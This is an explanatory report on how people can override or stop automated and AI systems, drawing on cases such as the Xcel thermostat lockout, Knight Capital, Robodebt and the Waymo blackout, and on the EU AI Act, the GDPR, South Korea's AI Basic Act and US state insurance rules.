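Home devices also raise the question of whose override should take priority. Denver7 (2022) reported that on 30 August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 Colorado households out of their smart thermostats for several hours. The day was hot, and a power plant had unexpectedly failed. The households had joined a voluntary programme that paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year to let Xcel adjust their air conditioning when demand was high. They could normally override these adjustments, but not in an emergency. Some residents said their homes reached 88 °F (31 °C).

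The dispute was about remote control, not machine learning. The simple radio switches that utilities have used on air conditioners for decades could have caused the same conflict. Better forecasts might have made such emergencies rarer, but they wouldn't have settled who could change the temperature during one.

Xcel locked the thermostats because, if everyone could opt out on the hottest day, the programme might fail when the grid needed it most, and the utility might have to cut power to whole neighbourhoods. But a householder may know that a baby or a sick parent is in the overheated room, which the utility can't tell from thermostat readings. The programme's terms allowed the lock, but a customer who had overridden every earlier adjustment could easily have forgotten that.

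A utility can plan for some people to opt out. If each of the 22,000 households reduced demand by 1 kW, the programme would save 22 MW. If a fifth of them opted out, it would still save 17.6 MW, and the utility could make up the difference by enrolling 5,500 more households with the same opt-out rate. The utility could also let each thermostat restart the cooling at an agreed temperature, which would protect a household even if the connection to the utility failed or nobody could press the button.

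### Nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator if a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit. In many reactors, the control rods fall into the core when the magnets that hold them lose power. A reactor that was producing 3,000 MW of heat still produces about 200 MW just after shutdown, so cooling has to continue.

Automatic safety systems at power plants have acted without human approval for decades, because engineers can test their logic thoroughly. A company that wanted to put a neural network in one would have to convince the regulator that it would work in every accident the plant is supposed to survive, including those with no operating data. Licensing therefore keeps AI out of most safety functions, even where no rule explicitly bans it.

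In its 2023 strategic plan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts AI into four levels, from software that helps a person decide to software that decides with no human intervention. It expects to scrutinise AI more closely at the higher levels. In a joint paper published in September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators consider the consequences of a failure as well as the AI's autonomy. Software that predicts when a pump will wear out can therefore face fewer demands than software that controls the pump in an accident.

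The suppliers' briefing proposes a stricter rule for generative AI, requiring a person to make the final decision in the most critical nuclear and grid systems. It would let other machine learning act alone even in those systems, on the grounds that it can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But another part of the briefing says that regulators should restrict any AI that supports or controls a reactor's safety functions.

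Determinism is a weak reason to trust a system. A neural network that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same input every time, and so can a language model if its developer turns off the randomness, but this doesn't show how either will respond to an input engineers haven't tried. A more useful idea in the briefing comes from earlier digital control systems, whose code was too long to verify completely. Engineers surrounded some of them with a simpler protective device that they could test fully. An AI could adjust the flow of water in a power plant within limits that such a device enforces, and changes to the AI wouldn't affect how the device works.

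## How do the needs change in driving, trading and welfare decisions?

Driving software needs control while the car is moving, trading software needs it before an order leaves the firm, and welfare software needs it before a wrong decision costs someone money. A driver may have a few seconds to prevent a crash. A trading firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before its staff find the fault, so automatic limits have to block bad orders. A welfare agency usually has weeks to correct a mistake, but it can make the same mistake thousands of times, and the people who receive its decisions can't stop the system.

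### How engineers grade a hazard in a car

The car industry has its own formal grade for controllability. It comes from ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles. Engineers start with a hazardous event, meaning a fault that occurs in a particular driving situation, and grade it in three ways. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Controllability depends on how many drivers could avoid the harm:

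| Class | Meaning | Drivers who could avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

The three grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the three grades gives the same result. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. If the total is lower, or any grade is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. A higher level requires stricter design, testing and review.

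Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that fail at night on a winding country road. The car could leave the road at speed, so the severity is S3. If people spend between 1% and 10% of their driving time on unlit roads at night, the exposure is E3. Suppose 95% of drivers could brake to a stop without an accident, so the controllability is C2. The three ratings add up to 8, so the headlight electronics need level B. If engineers gave each headlight its own power supply, a single fault would leave one headlight working. Perhaps 99% of drivers could then stop safely, and protection against that fault would need to meet only level A.

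These classes grade dangerous situations, not AI systems. Electronic Design notes that controllability here means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. A car might be highly controllable in the sense of TS 8200, because its driver can switch off every automated function at any time, and still have a C3 hazard because its steering could lock at 120 km/h. The standard deals with faults. If a camera works but the software mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, nothing has broken, so engineers turn to a companion standard, ISO 21448.

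The driver's chance of avoiding harm also changes with automation. Someone steering may cope easily with a sudden pull to the left, but someone watching a film may not. In a driverless taxi, engineers can't count on the passenger at all.

### Ten seconds to take over

Some cars drive themselves on motorways but need a person to take over when they reach their limits. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers such systems at speeds up to 130 km/h. The handover works roughly like this:

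1. The car detects a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over. It turns off any film on its built-in screens and keeps driving.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the car makes the warning more insistent within four seconds.
3. Ten seconds after the first warning at the earliest, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, in its own lane or in a safer place if it can reach one.
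4. The car then stays where it is until someone drives it away, and the driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the engine.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at the regulation's normal limit of 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. If the car doesn't slow down during the ten-second warning, it needs about 520 metres to stop for an unresponsive driver. That is feasible before a motorway exit, because the exit's location is known in advance, and the regulation requires the car to give the warning early enough.

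Handing control to the driver is not feasible if a load falls off a truck 100 metres ahead. The car has to brake or swerve by itself, and the regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, the car may also skip the ten seconds it otherwise gives the driver to take over, so that warning time is not guaranteed.

The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It must start a handover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, and it must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. These checks can establish that the driver is awake, but not that the driver has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

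Ten seconds is enough for most people to react. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers and cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which the mean time varied between studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. But some drivers are much slower than average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. If the car had been travelling at motorway speed, the slowest of those drivers would have taken the wheel after it had already been stationary for several seconds, perhaps in a lane of traffic.

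The takeover time also ends when the driver first does something deliberate, typically turning the steering wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way, but the danger may take much longer to resolve. Liang and colleagues compared the warning times that researchers had recommended with the takeover times in the same studies. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warnings left six seconds after that. The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, but a longer warning isn't always better, since drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues would like cars to adapt the warning to the driver and the traffic. Before asking for help, the car would then have to predict how long the driver will take to respond, and if it underestimated that time, it would give slow drivers too short a warning.

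Evidence from real roads supports leaving a margin after the takeover. Wang and Zhou studied ordinary driver assistance, which the driver has to supervise all the time and often takes over from without being asked. They examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time left until impact at current speeds fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, this time was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, on average.

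The takeovers did not necessarily cause the danger. Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and it keeps closing until the brakes have had time to work. Nobody knows what the assistance would have done if the driver had not taken over. But if all assistance switches off as soon as the driver touches the pedal, it does so close to the most dangerous moment, so automatic emergency braking should stay on during the handover.

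### When there is no driver

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so it needs to be able to stop by itself and contact a person for help. The carmaker can test the stopping in advance, but whether help arrives in time depends on how many other cars need it at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. Koopman called the incident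 an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started.

A small increase in requests from cars can cause a long wait. In an invented example, 40 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 80 a minute. If 120 a minute come in, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. Each car is working as designed, much like the home batteries that stay within their own limits while their combined output upsets the grid.

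Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a post from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, so staff might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote system treats every car separately. Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo also changed the software so that the cars cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but also remove a human check from some of the crossings where the car was unsure.

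The mobile network also failed in the power cut, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Remote help is therefore a poor fallback in a disaster that cuts the connection to the cars. Hundreds of stationary taxis could be much more dangerous after an earthquake than on a Saturday before Christmas, so a city might reasonably require the company to have people nearby who can move them by hand.

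### The new UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, record safety data in the vehicle and show that it drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185, the version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is still a draft in December 2026, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A UN official told AFP that it should take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China backed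 a twin version under a separate agreement that doesn't include mutual recognition.

The rules distinguish cars that need a person as a fallback from cars that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the car security company AUTOCRYPT, a car that needs a fallback person must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a controlled stop, called a "mitigated risk condition".

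Such a stop may not be safe for everyone else. In April, the engineering association SAE pointed out that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a car that had stopped successfully but in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under that wording, a taxi that stopped in the middle of a dark junction could count as a success. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN working group has since asked for permission to draft amendments to both versions. Unsafe stops would be a good first subject for those amendments.

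### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading software can do great damage before anyone understands what is happening. Knight Capital was an American firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order software malfunctioned for 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The software was conventional and used no machine learning. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

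Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated this function. When customers' orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old function. That function split each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop. The server kept sending orders and made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

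Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

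The staff then made things worse by removing the new code, which they suspected was at fault, from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers began to run the old function too. Knight had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. In terms of the timing condition, they spent nearly all their time deciding. Disconnecting first would have embarrassed the firm but probably cost it little.

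An automatic limit would have worked without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the orders after about one second. It would have worked equally well on a neural network's trades, because it only has to add them up.

### Limits, stop functions and what they leave behind

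A US rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to block orders that were erroneous or would exceed preset financial limits. Knight was the first firm to face enforcement under it, and paid $12 million, according to the SEC (2013).

European rules, in a Commission regulation of 2017 on algorithmic trading, are more specific about the stop function. They apply to trading algorithms whether or not these use AI. Among other things, a firm must have:

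- Limits that block or cancel orders with an unusual price, value or volume, and a cap on the number of messages sent to an exchange.
- A counter that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.
- A "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the exchanges it uses.

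The counter is closest to the safeguard that Knight lacked. The kill function matters for faults that the limits don't cover, but it can only cancel orders that haven't been filled. Once a trade is complete, the other party may already have sold the shares to someone else.

When Knight's orders stopped, it still owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy later at the market price. If prices moved against it by 1% on both sets of shares, it would lose another $66 million, even with all its software switched off.

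Stopping a trading program at the wrong moment can put even a healthy firm at risk. Suppose a program buys $10 million of shares in London and is about to sell a matching contract in Frankfurt, so that gains on one would offset losses on the other. If someone stops the program between the two trades, the firm holds $10 million of shares with no protection against a fall in price. It may be safer to let the software send only orders that shrink its existing positions, provided that the fault isn't in the part that tracks them. Otherwise a trader has to close the positions by hand, which requires authority, an independent record of what the firm holds and some recent practice.

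When many trading firms stop at once, they can hurt the whole market. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. Many automated traders paused because of their own safeguards, and with so few buyers left, some shares briefly sold for a cent. A five-second pause for all traders on the Chicago futures exchange helped by giving buyers time to return, and the price there stopped falling. Exchanges can impose such a pause because they operate independently of firms' software and see all the orders in their market.

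### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019, although its mistakes happened slowly enough for people to correct them. It used software to look for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. The software did not use machine learning either. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

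In an invented example, a woman is out of work for half the year and correctly receives A$550 a fortnight in benefits. In the other half she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Her earnings for the year average A$1,000 a fortnight, and the software treats her as having earned that amount while she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$5,850, although she reported everything truthfully.

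People in her position could ask the agency to review the debt and then go to a tribunal, but most had little chance of using these rights well. The early letters asked them to confirm their income without explaining the averaging, so a person who saw a correct yearly total might well have confirmed it and so created the debt. Those who suspected an error had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before. The agency had the legal power to ask employers for payroll records, and had often done so when its staff checked cases by hand. Under Robodebt it left that work to the people who received the letters, who had less time and money for it than the agency did.

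Some people learned of their alleged debts too late to dispute them. Deanna Amato found out about hers only when the government took her tax refund, because the letters had gone to an old address. The alleged debt was over A$2,700, but after she went to court, the government recalculated it as A$1.48.

Successful appeals also failed to stop the scheme. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings in those cases and didn't appeal, but it continued the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem couldn't cite them. An appeal normally corrects one decision, so when the calculation is wrong, someone must be required to review all the other decisions that used it.

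Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that at least one person who designs or uses a system should understand both how it works and its moral significance. Robodebt met at least part of that condition, because government lawyers warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging in this way was not consistent with the law. But the lawyers had no power to stop the software, and the people who could have stopped it went ahead. Someone who understands the problem also needs the authority to act on it, or someone else must have a duty to respond to their warning.

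In November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case in the Federal Court and stopped relying on averages alone. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It later refunded the money it had collected, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

A fairer design would have shown each person the calculation for each fortnight, so the woman in the example would have seen at once that it counted her as working in months when she was unemployed. The design would also have required the agency to find evidence for each fortnight before claiming a debt, and to wait for the outcome of a dispute before collecting. These changes would have worked largely because they would have made the scheme slower and far less profitable.

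### A learning system in Amsterdam

Machine learning makes the calculation harder to show, because there may be no single wrong step like the averaging. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of Smart Check, a machine-learning model that Amsterdam had built to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings its staff could inspect.

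Even so, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data until most of the difference was gone. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, without telling the investigators which cases the model had picked. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did without being better at finding real problems, and the city abandoned it.

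Amsterdam could stop because it had set up a fair comparison before relying on the model, and because its caseworkers were still doing the job. Applicants' appeals contributed almost nothing to that decision. A woman whom the model had wrongly flagged would have known only that an investigator wanted to see her bank statements. Even a clear explanation of her own score would not have shown her that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. A council representing welfare recipients had objected to the project from early on. Such a body, if it has access to the overall results, is probably a better safeguard against this kind of error than any number of individual appeals.

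The process was still unfair after the trial ended, because the caseworkers had biases of their own. But the city now had better evidence of the problem.

### Who can stop it, and what is left

| | Car with a driver on call | Driverless taxi | Trading software | Welfare software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | The driver, or the car itself | The car itself, or the company | An automatic limit, the firm or the exchange | The agency, the government or a court |
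| How fast | A few seconds for most drivers | Seconds for one car, perhaps hours to clear a fleet | A fraction of a second for a limit, minutes for people | A day once someone decides, but the decision can take years |
| What stopping leaves behind | A moving car to steer, or a stationary one in traffic | Stranded passengers and blocked streets | Open positions that can still lose money | Wrong debts, and money already taken |

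In all three sectors, stopping the system leaves problems that take people, equipment and records to fix. A driverless taxi company needs crews who can reach its cars when the phone network is down. A trading firm needs a trader who can sell billions of dollars of shares without the software that bought them. A welfare agency needs a list of everyone whose case went through the faulty calculation, because most of them will never have appealed.

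## Which laws set different control requirements for different sectors?

The ten-second warning in a self-driving car and the kill function at a trading firm each come from a law written for a single industry. The European Union's broader AI Act uses the same wording to require human oversight of AI in exam grading, power grids and medical devices, but lets the details vary with the risk. South Korea has a similar, shorter law. The United States has no general AI law of this kind, so most rules come from sector agencies and the states, and two patients with the same insurer can have different protection.

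### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers AI that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the current text, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
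- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The Act asks for these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The maker can build the measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it to carry out. For example, a company that sells essay-grading software might add a button for changing a grade and tell the exam board how many essays a marker should reread.

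This flexibility lets Article 14 cover both a grade that someone has two weeks to correct and a grid fault that causes damage in a second. But the article doesn't specify how much time an overseer should have, how many outputs one person may supervise, or how a maker should show that the overseer would notice an error. Makers have to decide these things first, and a regulator may later disagree.

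The article has a specific rule for AI that remotely identifies people from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, although a wrong match may do the most harm in these areas.

### How three systems come under the Act

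An AI system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act either because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring as an example of a listed use and robot-assisted surgery as an example of AI in a product.

An AI **exam grader** is on the list because it evaluates what students have learned. A human marker would oversee it, and would need to see the essay next to the proposed grade and be able to change that grade. Stopping the system safely could mean holding back the results until people have marked the papers. Article 14 gives these powers to the marker, so a student who wants a new grade has to rely on the exam board's appeals process or other laws.

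An **emergency controller for the grid**, which disconnects some customers to prevent a wider blackout, is on the high-risk list as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the law so that this term no longer covers software that only improves efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A forecast that helps a utility buy cheaper electricity would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk class. A tool that recommends grid switching plans is harder to classify because it may both save money and keep lines within their limits.

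An emergency controller acts too quickly for anyone to override, so operators can only set its limits in advance. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allow this kind of oversight, but the rule doesn't apply yet, so no court has decided the question.

A **diagnostic device**, such as software that looks for eye disease in photographs, is usually high-risk under the Act because EU medical device law requires an outside assessment of most diagnostic software. The overseer might be a nurse who can take another photograph or send the patient to a specialist despite a negative result. That power is of little use if nothing on the screen gives the nurse reason to doubt the result.

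| System | How the AI Act treats it | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exam grader | Listed use | From 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency grid controller | Listed use | From 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic device | Regulated product | From 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving car | Left mainly to vehicle law, which is due to adopt similar requirements | Not directly |
| Share-trading software | Not on the list; financial rules apply | Not at all |

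### The new dates

The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The rules for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need weren't ready.

Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a company first sells an essay grader in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its maker and users have until 2 August 2030. These exemptions spare companies from redesigning old products, but they also give companies a reason to launch just before the deadline and then put off major improvements.

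Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. That is true of Article 14, whose requirements have not changed, but the narrower definition of a safety component could take some energy software out of the high-risk class.

### Medical devices stay under the Act, for now

The AI Act sorts product laws into two groups, Sections A and B of its Annex I. Companies whose products fall under Section A must follow both the AI Act and the product law. For Section B products, companies mainly follow the product law, which is supposed to adopt the AI Act's requirements eventually. The amendment moved only machinery from Section A to Section B. Medical devices stayed in Section A and must comply by 2 August 2028, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms.

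According to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the European Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements for devices into sector law, but the Council, which represents national governments, prevailed. The compromise lets the Commission limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 14, where device law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

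The Commission's separate proposal to reform device law could go further by moving medical devices to Section B. The high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act that explicitly said so, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both laws and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The vote was 28 to 3, with six abstentions, and the full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, according to the Romanian news report *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* by Calea Europeană. Negotiations with the Council would follow, so the 2028 date is current law but may not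 stay in place for devices.

### A reviewer who can't change the result

A system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task such as sorting essays by subject. A company might claim this exemption for a grading program by arguing that a teacher confirms every grade. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper by the head of a compliance firm, this argument fails under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification if the teacher can't overturn the grade in practice.

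Suppose a teacher confirms a grade every 12 seconds on a screen that doesn't show the essays, and any change needs approval from a manager who always refuses. The software then determines the students' results just as it would without the teacher. Giving the teacher real power to change grades wouldn't automatically remove the program from the legal category, because its proposed grade could still influence the result.

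Bauer points out that a regulator can see whether a company has assigned and trained a reviewer, but can't easily see whether the reviewer can catch a mistake. A regulator could ask how often reviewers change a result. But if they changed only 1 grade in 1,000, the software might be excellent or the reviewers might not be reading the essays.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). As of early December, they still appear to be a draft. Adoption won't make them binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

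### A draft standard for every sector

Companies will probably look to technical standards for the detail that Article 14 leaves out. The main one for oversight is a draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published an English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The European committee responsible can still change the text in response. If the finished standard appears in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard, regulators will presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

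According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that sell AI or put it into service, and is "not specific to any particular sector". A standard can suit every sector if it requires makers to work out details such as how long an overseer has to act, without prescribing the answers.

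### One set of rules or many?

The strongest reason for common rules is that they leave fewer gaps. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed an earlier attempt to move medical devices to Section B, arguing that the devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful obligations attached to it, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law wouldn't solve this. Common rules also help with risks that older product laws weren't written for, such as biased training data or a model that behaves unpredictably. A hospital and a school that use the same language model could ask its maker for much of the same evidence.

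Industry groups reply that separate AI rules duplicate work. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples. Medical device law already requires the maker to show that the software works clinically and to monitor it after sale, so the paper argues that a second assessment for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. The group also argues that in AI-enabled glucose monitors, the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device.

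The industry's case is convincing for duplicate paperwork, but it supports dropping an oversight requirement only if device law contains an equivalent one. The treatment of machinery suggests a way to reduce paperwork and keep oversight. The Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into machinery law, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot will then come under one law without losing its oversight rules. Moving medical devices before anyone has written the replacement rules would be riskier.

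The amendment also tells the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and a sector's own law. The maker of an eye-screening system would probably benefit more from one set of tests that satisfies both laws than from either side winning. The sector's experts would still have to supply the numbers for those tests, as the car and finance industries have done.

### The right to ask for a person

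Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the GDPR, "controller" means the organisation responsible for the data, unlike in ISO/IEC's standards.

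Article 22 of the GDPR applies whether or not software counts as AI, so it could cover a scheme like Robodebt, whose simple averaging would probably fall outside the AI Act. It rarely applies when software switches power lines, because that isn't normally a decision about a particular person. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

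The GDPR's right to human intervention is weakened by its limit to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The GDPR still applied in the UK in 2020, when an algorithm set England's A-level grades. According to the UK's data protection regulator, Ofqual said that no automated decision-making took place because teachers and exam board officials were involved. On that reading, a student could lose the right to human intervention because a teacher had supplied a ranking weeks earlier.

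The EU's Court of Justice has since read Article 22 more broadly. In December 2023 it considered the case of SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A refusal can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs it. Similarly, a grading program remains high-risk under the AI Act even if a powerless teacher is involved.

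### South Korea's list

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's oversight rules will apply to listed uses. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas the law names. These areas include energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren.

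The list treats the three example systems a little differently from the EU's:

- The education entry covers assessment up to secondary school, so it wouldn't reach a program that grades university exams. The EU list covers all levels.
- The energy entry isn't limited to safety components, although the system must still be capable of a significant effect on people.
- Medical devices are on the same list as everything else, rather than coming in through product law.

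Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep records and have people supervise it. Unlike Article 14, the Act doesn't break supervision down into separate abilities. A company that has taken equivalent measures under another law can count them toward these requirements, which avoids some of the duplication that European device makers complain about.

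Korea's penalties are also much lighter than the EU's. Korean fines go up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. In the EU, breaching the high-risk rules can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A Korean hospital supplier may care more about its reputation or its customers' demands than about the fine.

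### Health insurance in the United States

American rules tend to cover one decision in one industry. For example, the FDA regulates medical devices, while states regulate much of private health insurance. Insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and several states have restricted how insurers may use AI to deny coverage.

| Rule | In effect from | What it requires |
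|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity; a qualified clinician decides |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, even partly |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial and use independent judgement |

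The wording matters when, for example, software recommends refusing a back operation and a doctor agrees after reading the patient's records. Nebraska's rule seems to allow this refusal because the software wasn't its sole basis. In Texas, the insurer would have to show that the software had no part in the decision, which is difficult if the doctor saw its recommendation first.

These laws limit denials much more tightly than approvals, which is sensible because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated. In Utah's prescription pilots, wrong approvals are the more obvious danger because the drug can injure someone, so doctors review the AI's approvals.

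A doctor's signature alone gives patients little protection. ProPublica (2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system applied to payment for care patients had already received. California's rule requires the clinician to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which is meant to prevent such quick approvals of a computer's answer.

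Medicare Advantage is a federal program in which private insurers cover older and disabled people. Federal guidance from 2024 lets these insurers use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing home care. They may not end the care based on that prediction alone, and must look at the patient's actual condition.

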